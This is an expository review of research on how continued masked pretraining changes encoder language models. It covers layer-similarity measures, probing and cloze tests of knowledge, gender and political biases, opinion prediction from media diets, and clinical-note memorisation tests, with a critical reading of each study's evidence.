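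$$r_\ell = \frac{1 - \text{CKA}(\text{detour}_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}{1 - \text{CKA}(\text{masked}'_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $\text{masked}'$ is the masked model with the other seed. A ratio of 1 means the methods differ no more than two seeds do. The ratio was close to 1 in the middle and deep layers, and between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7, which are nearest the input.

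A high ratio can accompany a small change. If two seeds diverge by 0.01 and two methods by 0.20, the ratio is 20, although the vectors are still fairly similar. In the deeper layers, a large change can accompany a low ratio, because divergence can't exceed 1. A ratio of at least 5 in the low layers means the seeds diverged by at most 0.2 there. If the 49.7% is an average over all 22 layers, the seeds must have diverged by an average of about 0.67 or more in the other 14. A typical deep layer then couldn't have a ratio above 1.5, however much the detour changed it.

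Touchent and de la Clergerie report that both methods changed the middle and deep layers heavily. Their published curves compare adapted models only with each other, not with the starting checkpoint, but they still support this conclusion for masked training. The two masked runs ended far apart in those layers, so at least one of them must have moved far from their shared checkpoint. In the low layers the two runs stayed close together, which could mean that masked training barely changes those layers or that it changes them in the same way every time.

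The difference between the methods also lasted, settling at 56.5% after 1.5 billion tokens of renewed masked training and varying by only 0.6 points over the next 8 billion. On three French tasks, the detour led by 1.3 to 3.1 points for every final-phase length the researchers tried, though most of these models shared a first phase.

They also suggest that the effect grows with model size, because the larger French model diverged by 67.2%. But that model trained on 2.5 times as much text, which could explain the extra divergence. Without an overall seed-noise figure for the model, chance could explain it too. The lack of a seed-noise figure also weakens their comparison with Gemma-3, a next-word model that they put through the reverse detour, using masked training. Gemma-3 diverged by only 26.3%, a result they treat as exploratory.

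### Freezing layers and transplanting them

CKA can locate a difference but can't show that the difference improves anything. For that, Touchent and de la Clergerie repeated the French base training while keeping a block of layers fixed:

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Masked training only | 58.9 |
| Detour, nothing frozen | 61.6 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during next-word training | 59.3 |
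| Detour, layers 8–14 frozen during next-word training | 61.2 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during the final masked phase | 61.2 |

Freezing the low layers during next-word training removed most of the benefit, whereas freezing the middle layers removed little. The blocks were of similar size, so the amount of the network left trainable doesn't fully explain the difference. This is good evidence that next-word training must change the low layers to help, at least in this one model. The last row shows that those layers don't need further adjustment once masked training resumes.

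These results don't establish that changing the low layers is enough, since the top seven layers were free to adapt in every run. Ordinary masked training was also never run with the low layers frozen. It might have lost two points as well, which would mean that the low layers matter for learning medical French by any method. The paper describes the 59.3 as matching masked training because a statistical test found no clear difference from 58.9 (p = 0.25), but that doesn't show that the two methods perform equally well.

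In a second experiment, the researchers tried to transfer the detour model's advantage to the masked model after training. They copied a block of layers from the detour model into the masked model, froze the result and trained a simple classifier on DiaMED, a set of clinical cases. Without any copying, the masked model scored 32.8 and the detour model 39.9. The masked model scored 31.9 with the detour model's low layers, 35.3 with its middle layers and 32.4 with its late layers. Copying only the attention parts of every layer gave 33.9, and copying only the remaining feed-forward parts gave 35.3. None of these changes closed more than 35% of the gap between the two models.

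The failed transplants don't necessarily contradict the freezing results, which singled out the low layers. Training fits each layer to the output of the one below it, and the masked model's upper layers had never received input from the detour model's lower ones. CKA doesn't detect this kind of mismatch because it ignores rotations, which do affect the next layer. The failures show that the benefit isn't contained in one removable block, but they don't show where the useful information is. A transplant between the two masked models that differed only in seed would have measured how much damage the operation does by itself, and the researchers already had both models.

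### How supervised fine-tuning differs

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes much less of the network. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT's layers before and after fine-tuning on three tasks. They used representational similarity analysis, which is related to CKA. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens in each model and correlates the two lists. (Touchent and de la Clergerie describe this as a CKA study.) Merchant and colleagues repeated BERT's original training three times and fine-tuned each copy, so their averages depend less on any single run.

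After fine-tuning on the sentence-pair task MNLI, the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. On the question-answering task SQuAD, the model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 of 12, then diverged quickly. Only fine-tuning on grammatical parsing reached further down, changing the model from layer 4 or 5 upward.

Tests that froze some of the layers gave consistent results. MNLI accuracy stayed roughly steady until the researchers also froze the last two layers, and SQuAD scores dropped when three or fewer layers could change. So in these tasks, the changes near the top were roughly the ones needed to maintain performance.

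Continued pretraining and fine-tuning differ in their effects, but the difference is hard to measure exactly. Fine-tuning used a few passes over hundreds of thousands of examples, whereas the French encoder processed 10 billion tokens, and the two studies used different models and similarity scores. Longer training might account for much of the deeper change seen with continued pretraining.

Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed a model's vectors for sentences from the new task far more than its vectors for ordinary Wikipedia sentences. A similar result for domain training would help explain why forgetting is sometimes mild. The French CKA comparison used only medical texts, so it can't show whether the vectors for everyday sentences changed as much.

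### Probes for grammar, word meaning and facts

CKA measures how much the vectors differ but not what information they hold. To test for that information, researchers freeze the encoder and train a small probing classifier, or probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the vectors alone. If the probe succeeds, the vectors must contain information about that property.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, as *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) warns. To measure this, Merchant and colleagues probed a BERT with random weights, and the probe still labelled parts of speech with an F1 of 83.9, compared with 97.5 for the trained model. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) also objects that such tests confuse grammar with meaning. A probe may find the subject of "The dog chased the ball" without any information about sentence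 structure, because dogs are more likely than balls to chase things.

Comparing the same probe before and after training avoids part of the problem, since the probe's own learning ability stays the same, but the results are still hard to interpret. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned encoders to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In RoBERTa's upper layers, a probe for swapped neighbouring words improved by 5.4 points when it read only the summary vector at the start of the text, but by only 1.7 when it read the average of all the token vectors. Much of the apparent new knowledge was already in the network, and fine-tuning had concentrated it in the summary vector.

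Fine-tuning on film reviews instead lowered the swapped-word score by 7.2 points with the summary vector and 4.9 with the average. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had lost the information or now held it in a form that a simple classifier can't separate. Cossu and colleagues found that scores on the same kind of test fell by about five points after training on physics abstracts, and this drop is ambiguous in the same way.

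Few studies have probed encoders for grammar or word meaning before and after continued masked training. Small tests by Cossu and colleagues provide some of the only direct evidence on grammar. Han and Eisenstein improved part-of-speech tagging for historical English, but they measured it after supervised training of the whole encoder, so their result is a task score rather than a probe result.

In *HistBERT*, Qiu and Xu (2022) continued BERT's training on American texts from the 1910s to the 2000s and tested how the model represented word meaning. They used 3,285 pairs of passages containing the same word, such as "virus" in a text about cancer and in one about software. Five people had rated how similar the word's meaning was in each pair. For each of 16 words, Qiu and Xu correlated those ratings with the similarity of the model's vectors for the word in the two passages.

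| Word | BERT | After historical text |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| card | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| brick | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| coach | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| signal | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| sphere | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The average correlation across all 16 words rose from 0.25 to 0.29, with increases for ten words and decreases for six. The number of words with a statistically significant correlation rose from 10 to 11. (The paper's text gives 12, but its table of p-values shows 11.) This is weak evidence of a general improvement. The result for "coach" is especially disappointing, because Qiu and Xu built the project partly around BERT's trouble telling historical uses of that word from modern ones. A smaller model trained on documents containing the word reached 0.44, barely above BERT. Qiu and Xu don't report a control for chance, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with historical language.

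Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, looked for facts layer by layer. They continued BERT's masked training on the passages of SQuAD in one model and on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, in another. Because BERT's word-prediction layer works only with the last layer's vectors, they trained a new one for each of the 12 layers while the encoder stayed frozen. They then had each layer complete cloze tests such as "The capital of Germany is ___." These are the percentages correct on the largest set of facts:

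| Model | Last layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29 | 34 |
| After masked training on SQuAD text | 15 | 23 |
| After masked training on MS MARCO text | 14 | 21 |

The second column counts a fact if at least one layer got it right. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the forgetting happened mostly in the last layers, and some of the lost answers were still available in lower layers. But the scores in the second column also fell, by 11 and 13 points, so a shift of information between layers explains only a small part of the loss.

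A new domain can't explain the SQuAD result well, because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which BERT had already trained on. The model made four passes over only about 500 articles. Restarting the training on so narrow a selection may have done the damage whatever the topic. Even on facts drawn from SQuAD itself, the last layer's score fell from 13% to 6%. (The paper's text reports a small improvement there, contrary to its own table.)

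### When the internals and the results disagree

A large internal change may be unnecessary for the benefit that accompanies it. Ladkat, Miyajiwala and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Simple and Efficient Task-Adaptive Pre-training for Text Classification*, ran TAPT on BERT twice for each of four tasks. One run updated the whole model. The other froze all 12 layers and updated only the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the accuracies were:

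| Masked training | IMDB | AGNews | Emotion | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| Whole model | 93.2 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 97.1 |
| Embeddings only | 93.0 | 89.8 | 93.3 | 97.1 |

Training only the embeddings did about as well as training the whole network, but the benefit was small either way. The gain on BBC News was three of 450 articles, and the researchers report no repeated runs. The result gives reason to doubt that TAPT needs to change every layer on easy tasks, but it doesn't show what longer training on a distant domain needs.

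The same study shows that probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy can move in opposite directions. After TAPT on AGNews, the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen encoder, fell from 85.3% to 83.3%, while accuracy after full fine-tuning rose by 0.1 points. On IMDB both rose, by 2.6 and 0.6 points respectively. The AGNews probe result alone would have given the false impression that masked training had harmed the model for that task.

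Similarity scores that compare a layer before and after training may not show how much the model relies on that layer. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four generative models on sentiment, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention changed, and estimated which connections the model relied on by removing the key information from the input and tracing the effect on its answer. Disrupting those connections hurt performance far more than disrupting the same number of random ones. The layers that changed most were largely not the layers that contained the most important components. An important layer may change little because general pretraining already fitted it for the task. This was supervised training, so the pattern may differ in continued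 masked training.

The amount of change also doesn't reliably show whether the change was good or bad. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared the generative model Llama-3-8B with versions of it that had each received different further training. Versions whose last layer differed more from the original's, as measured by CKA, tended to have a lower loss in further training but a higher perplexity on held-out text. Both correlations were modest (0.38 and 0.35 in absolute value), so CKA accounted for less than 15% of the variation in either ranking.

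## Fill-in-the-blank tests of knowledge and opinion

A cloze test is a sentence with a missing word, which a masked language model fills in using its existing word-prediction layer. Researchers can therefore test what the model has learned without training a probe, which might learn the task itself. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) set the pattern for many later tests. It turned known facts into cloze sentences, ranked the correct word against every other word in a fixed list, and treated a high rank as a sign of factual knowledge.

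In a cloze test, the researcher chooses which word to blank out, such as a legal term, a pronoun or a patient's name, whereas masked loss is measured on randomly chosen gaps. The disadvantage is that the result depends on how the researcher words the sentence and which answers count.

### Legal terms at home and abroad

Stammbach ran eight legal cloze tests on ModernBERT before and after the training on US court opinions that improved its results on legal tasks. Each item is a passage from a legal document with a term or number hidden, and the model ranks a fixed list of possible answers. These are the percentages of gaps for which the right answer came first:

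| Hidden answer | Base, before | Base, after | Large, before | Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US legal terms | 38 | 50 | 53 | 62 |
| US crimes | 39 | 45 | 52 | 55 |
| US contract types | 18 | 21 | 27 | 41 |
| US contract section titles | 7 | 26 | 16 | 40 |
| Canadian criminal code sections | 16 | 19 | 22 | 21 |
| EU court terms | 29 | 27 | 38 | 33 |
| European human rights articles | 24 | 26 | 29 | 27 |
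| European human rights terms | 39 | 38 | 52 | 47 |

Both models improved on all four US tests. On the four foreign tests, the large model got worse on all of them, while the base model got worse on two and better on two. Stammbach attributes the European losses to the difference between US opinions and European human rights text. Most of the small changes could be noise, since each model size was trained only once and the Canadian test has only about 320 items. The large model's five-point drops on the two sets of European terms are less likely to be noise. However, it started from a higher score, and even after the drop it filled in more human rights terms correctly than the base model did before or after training.

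The gain on US terms may be partly due to memorisation, as with the legal citation tasks, because the test passages come from published US opinions that were probably in the model's training text with the answers in place. But memorisation can't explain the whole improvement, because the contract passages come from company filings, which were not in the training text, and the gains on section titles were the largest.

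The base model that Stammbach trained from scratch on the same opinions did even better on US terms (56%) and section titles (59%). That comparison is less reliable because the model has its own legal vocabulary, so a term that is a single token for one model may be three for another, and the models would then have to fill different numbers of blanks.

### A word that one model has and another must assemble

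The Turkish legal encoder HukukBERT shows how much the vocabulary can matter. Its lead of about 21 points over a standard Turkish BERT overstates the gain from further training. Its developers started from a different Turkish BERT with a larger vocabulary, which scored 71.9% on the same 750 items, so adaptation and the new tokenizer together added 12.5 points.

In one example from *HUKUKBERT*, the missing word is "tereke" (estate), the legal term for the property that passes to the heirs as a whole when someone dies. HukukBERT gave it a probability of 0.92, while the starting model gave 0.59 to "miras", the everyday word for inheritance. The starting model's second choice, at 0.10, was "terek", which is probably the first piece of "tereke" in its vocabulary. An older Turkish legal model ranked "terek" first, and the developers marked it wrong. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from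 HukukBERT having the term as a single token.

HukukBERT's training also prepared it for this kind of question, since its developers aimed 30% of their masking at a list of more than 40,000 legal terms. They had generative models write the test passages so that none could appear in the training text, but a sentence that defines a legal term may still closely follow the wording of a statute.

HukukBERT led on both the cloze test and a practical task, dividing court decisions into sections. The developers say that the cloze score corresponds to performance on the practical task, but the older legal model beat the starting model on the cloze test (75.5% versus 71.9%) and divided fewer decisions without error (81.9% versus 84.3%).

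### Men, women and hospital notes

A cloze test can also measure unwanted associations that a model has learned. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) continued training SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific text, on intensive-care notes from the same hospital as those Alsentzer and colleagues had used. They wrote sentences in the style of the notes, such as "this is a 45 yo ___ with a pmh of diabetes" (a 45-year-old with a past medical history of diabetes), and compared the model's probabilities for male and female words in the gap.

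A model may prefer "man" to "woman" in any sentence, so they adjusted for that. If $P(w)$ is the probability of a gender word in the medical sentence and $P_0(w)$ is its prior, meaning how readily the model predicts the word anyway, the score is

$$s(w) = \log\frac{P(w)}{P_0(w)}$$

A score of zero means that the medical context makes no difference, and 0.69 means that it doubles the probability. The table gives the average male score minus the average female score, so a positive number is a lean towards men:

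| Topic | SciBERT | After hospital notes | Men among the hospital's patients with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | −0.19 | +1.86 | 64.6% |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | +1.07 | 56.3% |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | +0.84 | 55.8% |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | +0.04 | +0.72 | 51.9% |
| Heart disease | −0.13 | +0.62 | 58.7% |
| Addiction | −0.11 | +0.54 | 57.4% |
| Mental illness | −0.25 | +0.35 | 48.4% |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% |

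Before the training, male and female scores differed significantly on two of the eight topics. Afterwards they differed significantly on seven, all leaning towards men. The significance tests overstate the evidence, because the thousands of sentences per topic seem to vary mainly in details such as age and abbreviation, and there was only one training run. But the scores shifted in the same direction on all eight topics, which is unlikely to be an accident of wording.

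Zhang and colleagues point out that a gap is not always a fault, since some conditions are more common in one sex. They give hypertension as an example of a gap that is hard to defend, because it affects men and women about equally. A difference of 0.84 means that the mention of hypertension favoured male words over female ones by a factor of about 2.3. The hospital's own figures don't justify that either, because men were 55.8% of the patients with hypertension and about 56% of the patients in the study's prediction tasks, so the diagnosis gives almost no information about a patient's sex.

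*Hurtful Words* explains that the model moved towards the majority gender in the notes. HIV fits this explanation well, since it has both the highest share of men and the largest gap. Mental illness doesn't, because most of those patients were women and the model still moved towards men. Training on the notes may have made the model favour male words in clinical sentences generally, and the adjustment may not have removed this effect.

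To see whether such associations affect predictions, the researchers froze the encoder and trained classifiers for 57 clinical tasks. The share of true cases that the classifier found differed significantly between men and women on 13 tasks, and was higher for men on eight of them. On 33 tasks, it differed between other patients and those on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. These gaps matter to a hospital, but they can't be attributed to continued pretraining, because Zhang and colleagues give no results for SciBERT without training on the notes. The paper's most striking example can't be attributed to it either, because it came from SciBERT before it was trained on any hospital notes. Given a note about a violent patient, that model completed "sent to" with "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a black one.

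They also tried to remove gender from the encoder by training it against a second network that predicted the patient's gender from the encoder's vectors. Afterward, nine tasks showed a significant gap in cases found, down from 13. The second network could no longer predict gender well, but a new classifier still could. For the legal models, Stammbach leaves social bias to future work.

### Six political diets

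In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether continued pretraining on news and forum posts, which record people's opinions, would shift a model's political leaning. They assembled six collections of similar size, one each of left-leaning, centre and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit. The centre Reddit text came from forums that weren't about politics. They filtered out probable hate speech to test the effect of ordinary text. Each Reddit collection had between 0.8 and 0.95 million posts, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens, far fewer than the billions used for DAPT in 2020. They trained RoBERTa for up to 20 passes over each collection.

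They scored the results with the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. It places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. An encoder can't tick a box, so the procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model a statement, followed by "I ___ with this statement."
2. Take the ten likeliest words for the gap.
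3. Add up the probabilities of words on an agreeing list ("agree", "support", "endorse") and on a disagreeing list ("disagree", "oppose", "reject").
4. Record whichever total is larger as the answer. Rescale the totals to add up to one, and if they differ by more than 0.3, count the answer as strong.

Suppose the agreeing words have a total probability of 0.36 and the disagreeing words 0.24. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4, so the answer is "agree". If further training changes the totals to 0.18 and 0.42, the rescaled values are 0.3 and 0.7, and the answer becomes "strongly disagree". A moderate change in probability can therefore move an answer across most of the scale.

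Left-leaning text generally moved the model left or towards the libertarian end, and right-leaning text did the opposite. By far the largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. Feng and colleagues report average changes of 1.60 on the social axis and 0.61 on the economic axis for Reddit, and 0.64 and 0.90 for news.

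Those averages may understate how far a typical model moved. The left-leaning Reddit model moved by 6.00 on the social axis, so the average size of the three Reddit shifts must be at least 2.00. The published average of 1.60 would make sense if shifts in opposite directions cancelled each other out.

Training on more text and for more passes did not make the models steadily more extreme. Text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 mostly moved them further from the centre than earlier text did. Right-leaning Reddit was an exception, as the later text gave an economic score further to the left.

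Unlike *Hurtful Words*, this method doesn't adjust for words that the model prefers regardless of context. A model that always favoured "agree" would still get a position on the compass, which would depend only on how the questionnaire's statements were worded. Reddit users also argue a lot, so training on their posts might make "disagree" more likely after any statement. This can't explain all of the results, because left-leaning and right-leaning text tended to move the model in opposite directions. But it could explain part of a large shift like the one on left-leaning Reddit. Testing each statement together with its negation would have helped to distinguish a political shift from a general preference for "disagree".

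### Where the classifiers' mistakes went

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four left-leaning and right-leaning versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. This is a better test of whether the political text matters, since it doesn't depend on the questionnaire. The first three rows show balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, and the others show scores on hate speech aimed at particular groups:

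| Test | RoBERTa | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, first dataset | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Hate speech, second dataset | 90.3 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| Misinformation | 88.8 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Against black people | – | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Against LGBTQ+ people | – | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
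| Against white people | – | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Against men | – | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech stayed within one point of the original model's, but accuracy differed by target group in ways the overall score doesn't show. Models trained on left-leaning text were one or two points better at detecting hate speech against black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting it against white people.

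The right-leaning news model was better at detecting hate speech against men, but the right-leaning Reddit model had the lowest score of all. The paper's summary nevertheless lists men among the groups that right-leaning models protect better. There is no breakdown by group for the original RoBERTa, so it's unclear whether the political text improved detection for some groups or harmed it for others.

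Overall accuracy on misinformation fell by 2.8 points after training on right-leaning Reddit. Feng and colleagues report that the left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and that the right-leaning models did the reverse. This is plausible, but the samples for single outlets are small. For example, one model's 96.3% on *National Review* matches 26 correct answers out of 27.

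They propose combining the models' predictions to make use of their differences. The combination reached 90.2% and 91.8% on the two hate speech datasets, about one and a half points above the best single political model, and 90.9% on misinformation, about two points above. However, combining several models usually helps even when they differ only by random seed. The study has no such comparison, so the gains may not come from the mix of political views.

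### Predicting what an audience will answer

Feng and colleagues see a hazard in models absorbing their sources' views. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) wanted this effect in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They trained BERT on one news outlet's coverage and used the model to estimate how that outlet's audience would answer a survey.

Their main study concerned the coronavirus in spring 2020. They kept BERT's own weights fixed and trained small added components called adapters. For each of CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* and NPR, they trained for 20 passes over the outlet's online coronavirus articles from the week before each survey, about 384 articles on average. They chose BERT over RoBERTa because BERT's original training text contained no online news, which made it easier to identify the source of a change.

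They rewrote each survey question as a sentence with a gap and two opposite answers. The score for an answer $w$ is its probability after the training divided by its probability before:

$$s(w) = \frac{P_{\text{adapted}}(w)}{P_{\text{BERT}}(w)}$$

One question concerned closing most businesses to deal with the outbreak, and the answers were "necessary" and "unnecessary". Plain BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188. Suppose that training on one outlet raises this to 0.282, while "unnecessary" goes from 0.010 to 0.008. The scores are then:

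- "necessary": 0.282 / 0.188 = 1.5
- "unnecessary": 0.008 / 0.010 = 0.8

The division matters because "necessary" is the more common word and would have the higher raw probability regardless of what the outlet had published. The ratio shows which answer training on the outlet's news made more likely.

Chu and colleagues compared these scores with answers from the Pew Research Center's surveys of more than 12,000 American adults, who had named their main source of news. With 32 questions, two answers each and four audiences, they had 256 pairs of a score and a survey percentage. The correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for plain BERT and 0.237 for a simple model that counted word sequences in the same news. In a regression, the score explained about 27% of the variation in the survey answers. The scores predict survey answers much too weakly to replace a poll, and the researchers don't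 propose using them that way.

The result depends heavily on adding the probabilities of synonyms such as "required" and "compulsory" to that of "necessary". Without this step, the correlation was only 0.190. The printed formula adds synonyms to the numerator but not the denominator. If the synonyms had a total probability of 0.06 in BERT, a model that had learned nothing from the news would score (0.188 + 0.06) / 0.188, or about 1.3, instead of 1. Words with many likely synonyms would get high scores even without training on news. This may be an error in the printed formula rather than in the calculation, but it matters for anyone reusing the method.

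### Controls for wording, medium and audience

The method was robust to changes of wording. The correlation was 0.500 when the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms and 0.406 when they translated the sentences into Dutch and back. Training on television or radio transcripts instead of web articles gave similar results. The correlation for web articles was higher for the *New York Times* (0.54), whose audience mostly read news online, than for Fox News (0.38), whose audience mostly didn't. This difference would be expected if the training text affected the results, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

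The control for demographics is much weaker than it looks. Chu and colleagues added each audience's age, education, race and sex to the regression and found that none was a significant predictor. Each question contributes two rows per audience, one for each answer, and the demographics in both rows are identical. If 62% of an audience choose one answer and 37% the other, the audience's average age can't explain the difference. The regression would have shown almost no effect of demographics even if they shaped every opinion in the survey.

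The score by itself was also no longer significant in that larger regression. The interaction between the score and the share of the audience that followed coronavirus news very closely did predict the answers. By the published coefficients, a higher score was associated with more people choosing an answer only when that share was above about 39%. This supports the idea that the method works for people who follow the news, but the result is more conditional than the single correlation suggests.

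A more informative control would be to swap the audiences. If a model trained on Fox News predicted the answers of CNN's viewers as well as those of Fox's own, it would have learned about the coronavirus in general rather than about either audience. The main results don't include this comparison, but they do include 22 monthly questions about the economy, on which the method failed, as one would expect. The correlation was only 0.104 overall. It was 0.376 for questions about how the country had been doing, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had been doing, which news outlets have no information about.

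### Prompts, forced choices and opinions

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues make the best-known criticism of using political questionnaires on language models. They gave ten generative models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and the four possible answers, without telling them to choose one. Even the most compliant model gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time, and most of the GPT models never gave one. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had forced models to choose. They argue that an answer a model gives only when forced to is poor evidence of its values.

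Feng and colleagues' study was one of the two exceptions, since it let generative models answer freely and then classified the text. But its test of RoBERTa forced a choice more completely than any chatbot study did. An encoder always assigns probability to some words for the blank, and the scoring counts only the words that express agreement or disagreement. It treats small total probabilities for these two groups the same as large ones, so it records an answer even when the model treats the statement as irrelevant to the blank.

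The wording of the question also affects the scores. Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical versions of the question on two models. GPT-3.5's social score was −1.9 when they asked how it "perceives" the statements and −4.4 when they told it to "state" its opinion. On 23 of the 62 statements, it agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. If RoBERTa is about as sensitive, its six-point shift after training on left-leaning Reddit is too large to be an effect of wording, but most of its other shifts could be. This comparison is rough because GPT-3.5 and RoBERTa are very different models.

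Feng and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They paraphrased the statements with six tools, tried seven prompts, and judged the models' positions to be moderately stable. They also found similar results with a second questionnaire. But all seven prompts end by asking for a written response, which suits a generative model, and none has a blank like the one RoBERTa filled. These checks also tested the models' positions, whereas the main finding is about how far training moved them. A biased question can still measure that change fairly if the bias is the same before and after training, but nobody has shown whether it is.

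Later studies of generative models mostly support the critics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) finds that the prompt strongly affects models' scores both before and after fine-tuning, and questions whether the test is valid for language models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the order of the options each changed the scores of all seven models with more than a billion weights. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the official translations of the questionnaire may not be equivalent, so a model whose apparent political position changes between languages may just be answering different questions.

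*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that a fixed set of answers loses nuance, but cites evidence that different questionnaires agree on which way a model leans. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which looks for political shifts after fine-tuning, has a more careful design than the earlier work. It reads the probabilities of the answers with the options in both orders and adds a German voting-advice questionnaire as a second check. Both checks would be easy to apply to an encoder.

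Better prompts would not settle whether a word's probability reflects an opinion held by the model. RoBERTa learned to predict how people finish sentences. If "disagree" becomes more likely after a statement about obeying authority, the simplest reading is that the people who wrote the new training text would tend to disagree with the statement. Chu and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of how an audience will answer a survey and check it against the actual answers, so their method can work even if the model believes nothing. The Reddit study has no survey of the forums' users to check its scores against.

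Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a particular use and testing the model in that use. By that standard, the 62 statements are decent evidence that political text changed RoBERTa's predictions in one kind of sentence. A moderation team would care more about whether the text also changed which hate speech a classifier misses. The evidence for that comes from the fine-tuned classifiers, which differed by only a point or two.

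## Attempts to recover training text

The cloze tests showed that training on hospital notes made one model favour male words in sentences about HIV. The same training might also teach a model that a particular man has HIV, which would matter far more if the hospital published the weights.

Domain training carries a greater risk than general pretraining that someone could recover the training text. The text is often private, and there may be so little of it that the model sees each passage many times. Clinicians also copy text from one note into the next, as Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, and models memorise repeated text more readily. Groups often publish their adapted weights despite this risk.

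Researchers test for memorisation in two ways. In an extraction test, they try to get information they don't already have from the model. In a membership test, they start with a complete text and try to determine whether the model was trained on it.

### Looking for patients in a clinical BERT

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran extraction tests in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* They used MIMIC-III, the intensive-care notes on which Alsentzer and colleagues trained their clinical model. They filled the placeholders for patients' names with random names from US government lists so that they could study leaks without exposing anyone. They then continued BERT's masked training on 1.2 million notes about 27,906 patients.

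Only 0.3% of the sentences contained a patient's last name, so the researchers also trained two models from which names should be easier to recover. They trained one on notes with the patient's name at the start of every sentence, and the other only on short sentences that each gave a patient's name and one of their conditions.

In the first test, they gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" and ranked possible conditions by how well they fitted the gap. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have. Guessing gives 0.5. They took the conditions either from diagnostic codes in the records or from a program that searched the notes:

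| Ranking | Diagnostic codes | Conditions found in notes |
|---|---|---|
| By how common each condition is | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| BERT-base, ordinary notes | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| BERT-large, ordinary notes | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| BERT-base, name in every sentence | 0.616 | 0.541 |
| BERT-base, name-and-condition sentences only | 0.614 | 0.784 |

Every model did worse than the baseline in the first row, which gives all patients the same list of conditions without using their names. Some personal information could still have leaked, since a model could hold it and still be bad at ranking common conditions. A better test is whether including the name improves a model's predictions.

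Lehman and colleagues used a probe to judge whether a patient had a condition. For diagnostic codes, it scored 0.917 when the input contained the patient's name and the condition, and 0.932 when it contained only the condition. When they trained a separate probe for each condition, so that the probes couldn't rely on how common a condition was, average scores were between 0.44 and 0.58.

The models trained on ordinary notes didn't reveal who the patients were either. Given a first name, they ranked the last names of patients from the training notes barely higher than those of other patients (0.503 for BERT-base). The model trained only on name-and-condition sentences scored 0.733, so BERT can memorise names when the training text consists of little else.

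Finally, they generated 500,000 passages from each of three models and looked for the names whose probability had risen most compared with another BERT. Of the top 100 names from the model trained on notes with names in every sentence, 84 belonged to patients, compared with 16 for the model trained on ordinary notes. Plain BERT, which was not trained on the notes, produced 34, though the researchers ranked its names using the clinical model. Some of these names were also ordinary words, such as "young".

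When the ordinary clinical model generated a sentence with both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time. The ranking by frequency got 24.1% of its top ten guesses right, so a model could do about as well just by mentioning common conditions. Lehman and colleagues call the results of this test inconclusive.

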